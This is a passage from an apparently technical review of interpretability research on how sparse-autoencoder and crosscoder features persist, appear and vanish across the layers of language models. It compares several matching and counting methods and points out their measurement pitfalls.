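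Crosscoders have their own bias, which depends on the penalty. Under the formula above, a latent with a direction of length 1 at all 18 layers adds 18 to the penalty per unit of activation, the same as 18 separate latents. Lindsey and colleagues also discuss using the square root of the summed squared lengths, which would reduce this to 4.2 and favour latents that span many layers.

A crosscoder latent also has only one value per token, so it can't represent a feature that appears at layer 5 on some tokens and layer 9 on others. Lawson and colleagues reported this pattern.

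Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, question whether decoder lengths measure persistence. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. For each latent, they divided the sum of its decoder lengths by the largest one. This ratio is 1 for a latent at a single layer and 8 for one spread evenly across all eight, and it averaged above 7. They then removed one layer's input at a time and measured how much the latent's value changed. The same ratio, calculated from these changes, averaged only about 2.

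The features may exist at more than two layers despite the low figure, because the encoder can read a feature present at all eight from any one of them and ignore the rest. The gap shows that a latent's apparent lifetime depends on whether researchers look at the encoder or the decoder. It also depends on training. When Demou and colleagues hid random layers from the encoder and tied the layers' weights together, the encoder-based figure roughly doubled, although the language models were the same.

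Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, build persistence into the objective more explicitly by training each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer. In eight models, neighbouring layers' latents corresponded more closely than with other methods. As they point out, the training partly optimises for this correspondence, so the scores aren't independent evidence that features persist.

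### Matching neighbouring layers

Researchers can also keep the separate SAEs and match their latents afterwards. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer. They compared activations on 10 million tokens and counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. A latent for the word "panic" passed through from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers.

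The threshold is strict. If two on/off latents are each active on 1% of tokens and share 94% of those tokens, their correlation is 0.94, so the method would record one disappearance and one appearance.

A bigger problem is that separately trained SAEs often disagree about a single layer. Suppose 90% of features persist, but a second SAE finds the same latent only half the time. Then only 45% of latents will have a match in the next layer, and a true turnover of 10% will look like 55%. To correct for this, researchers would need to match the latents of two SAEs trained on the same layer, using the same threshold as between layers. The turnover measured in GPT-2 could be mostly disagreement between SAEs.

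The features of vanished latents might also still be present in the part of the activation that the next SAE fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues checked this by measuring the next SAE's error along each vanished latent's direction, and found no sign of the missing features. This is useful evidence against that explanation, but the test could miss a feature that had rotated.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents by their weights instead. They looked for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimises

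$$\sum_i \lVert w_i^A - w_{\pi(i)}^B \rVert^2$$

where $w_i^A$ contains the weights of latent $i$ at layer $A$. Because activation vectors grow with depth, they first used each latent's activation threshold to put the weights on a comparable scale. A language model then judged whether the descriptions of paired latents meant the same thing. In Gemma 2 2B, latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed recognisably similar for about five layers. In the earliest layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning.

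That failure is weak evidence of rapid turnover, because the dictionaries' L0 jumped between 59 and 141 over the first five layers. Layers matched better when Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar L0. The early latents may also have been harder to describe.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced where features in Gemma 2 2B come from by comparing each latent with its closest matches in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. If only the residual stream has a good match, the layer probably carried the feature forward. If the residual stream and the output of a sublayer (MLP or attention) both have one, the sublayer probably processed an existing feature. A good match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the feature is new.

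Laptev and colleagues tested these categories on four kinds of text by checking which of a latent's matches were active when it was. Layers 0 to 5 had many latents with no active match, and layers 6 to 15 were more stable. New latents from the MLP became more common around layer 18 and then declined, while latents carried over from the previous layer became more common. Deleting an active match often switched off the later latent, so some of the links are causal.

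This seems to conflict with the high turnover in GPT-2's late layers, but the two studies used different measurements as well as different models. Balcells and colleagues counted every latent in a dictionary and required a nearly perfect correlation. Laptev and colleagues looked only at latents active on sampled tokens and required their matches to be active on the same token. That test is much easier to pass and gives more weight to common latents. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-2 replaces more features near the end than Gemma does.

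Persistence may also depend on what a feature represents. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the pairs of latents with the most similar directions at neighbouring layers also had similar descriptions. These were overwhelmingly latents for single tokens such as "Matt" and "Scott". An average lifetime based on easily matched latents could therefore reflect the persistence of features for names more than that of abstract features.

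### From turnover to a count by depth

Even perfect matching wouldn't give the change in $M$ if both dictionaries have the same size. Suppose each has 16,384 latents and 10,000 of them form one-to-one pairs. Then 6,384 latents disappear and 6,384 appear. The net change is zero whatever the layers contain, because the researcher chose the same $D$ for both.

With a crosscoder, the number of latents can differ between layers, because a researcher can count those whose decoder length at a given layer is above some threshold. But the count depends on the threshold. Suppose 1,000 latents peak at each of 18 layers, and each latent's decoder length halves with every layer of distance from its peak. At a threshold of 10% of the peak length, a middle layer has 7,000 latents and the first layer has 4,000. At 40%, the numbers are 3,000 and 2,000. The same number of latents peak at every layer, but the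 middle layer has a higher count at both thresholds because it includes latents that peak in layers on both sides.

Another approach is to remove whatever an earlier layer can predict before counting what is new. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, do this by training a later layer's SAE on

$$r = x^{\ell'} - (A\,x^\ell + c)$$

where the matrix $A$ and vector $c$ give the best linear prediction from layer $\ell$. If the network simply rotates all its features, the prediction is perfect and none of them look new. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the linear map explained a large part of the later activations, and in Gemma it explained less when the layers were farther apart.

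Superposition limits this method. In the earlier example of two features stored in one number, suppose the next layer keeps the first feature and removes the second. A linear map recovers only half of the first feature's variance, so the other half remains in $r$ and looks new. Poduval and colleagues also gave every SAE 65,536 latents, so the size of their dictionaries doesn't measure the number of new features.

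A feature may also stay in the stream after the last layer that uses it, and a probe can still find it there. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, even though replacing the direction's value with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output after the first token. An SAE trained partly to preserve the output used only two latents around that direction.

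One recent count levels off, but it counts parts of the network's weights instead of features. Shi and colleagues split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple components, only some of which matter for any given input. The number of live components stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available grew eightfold. In the same comparison, the number of live latents in transcoders, including those that span layers, kept growing with the dictionary. A stable component count could show where a network does more computation, but one component may affect many features, and features carried through the stream need no new component at each layer.
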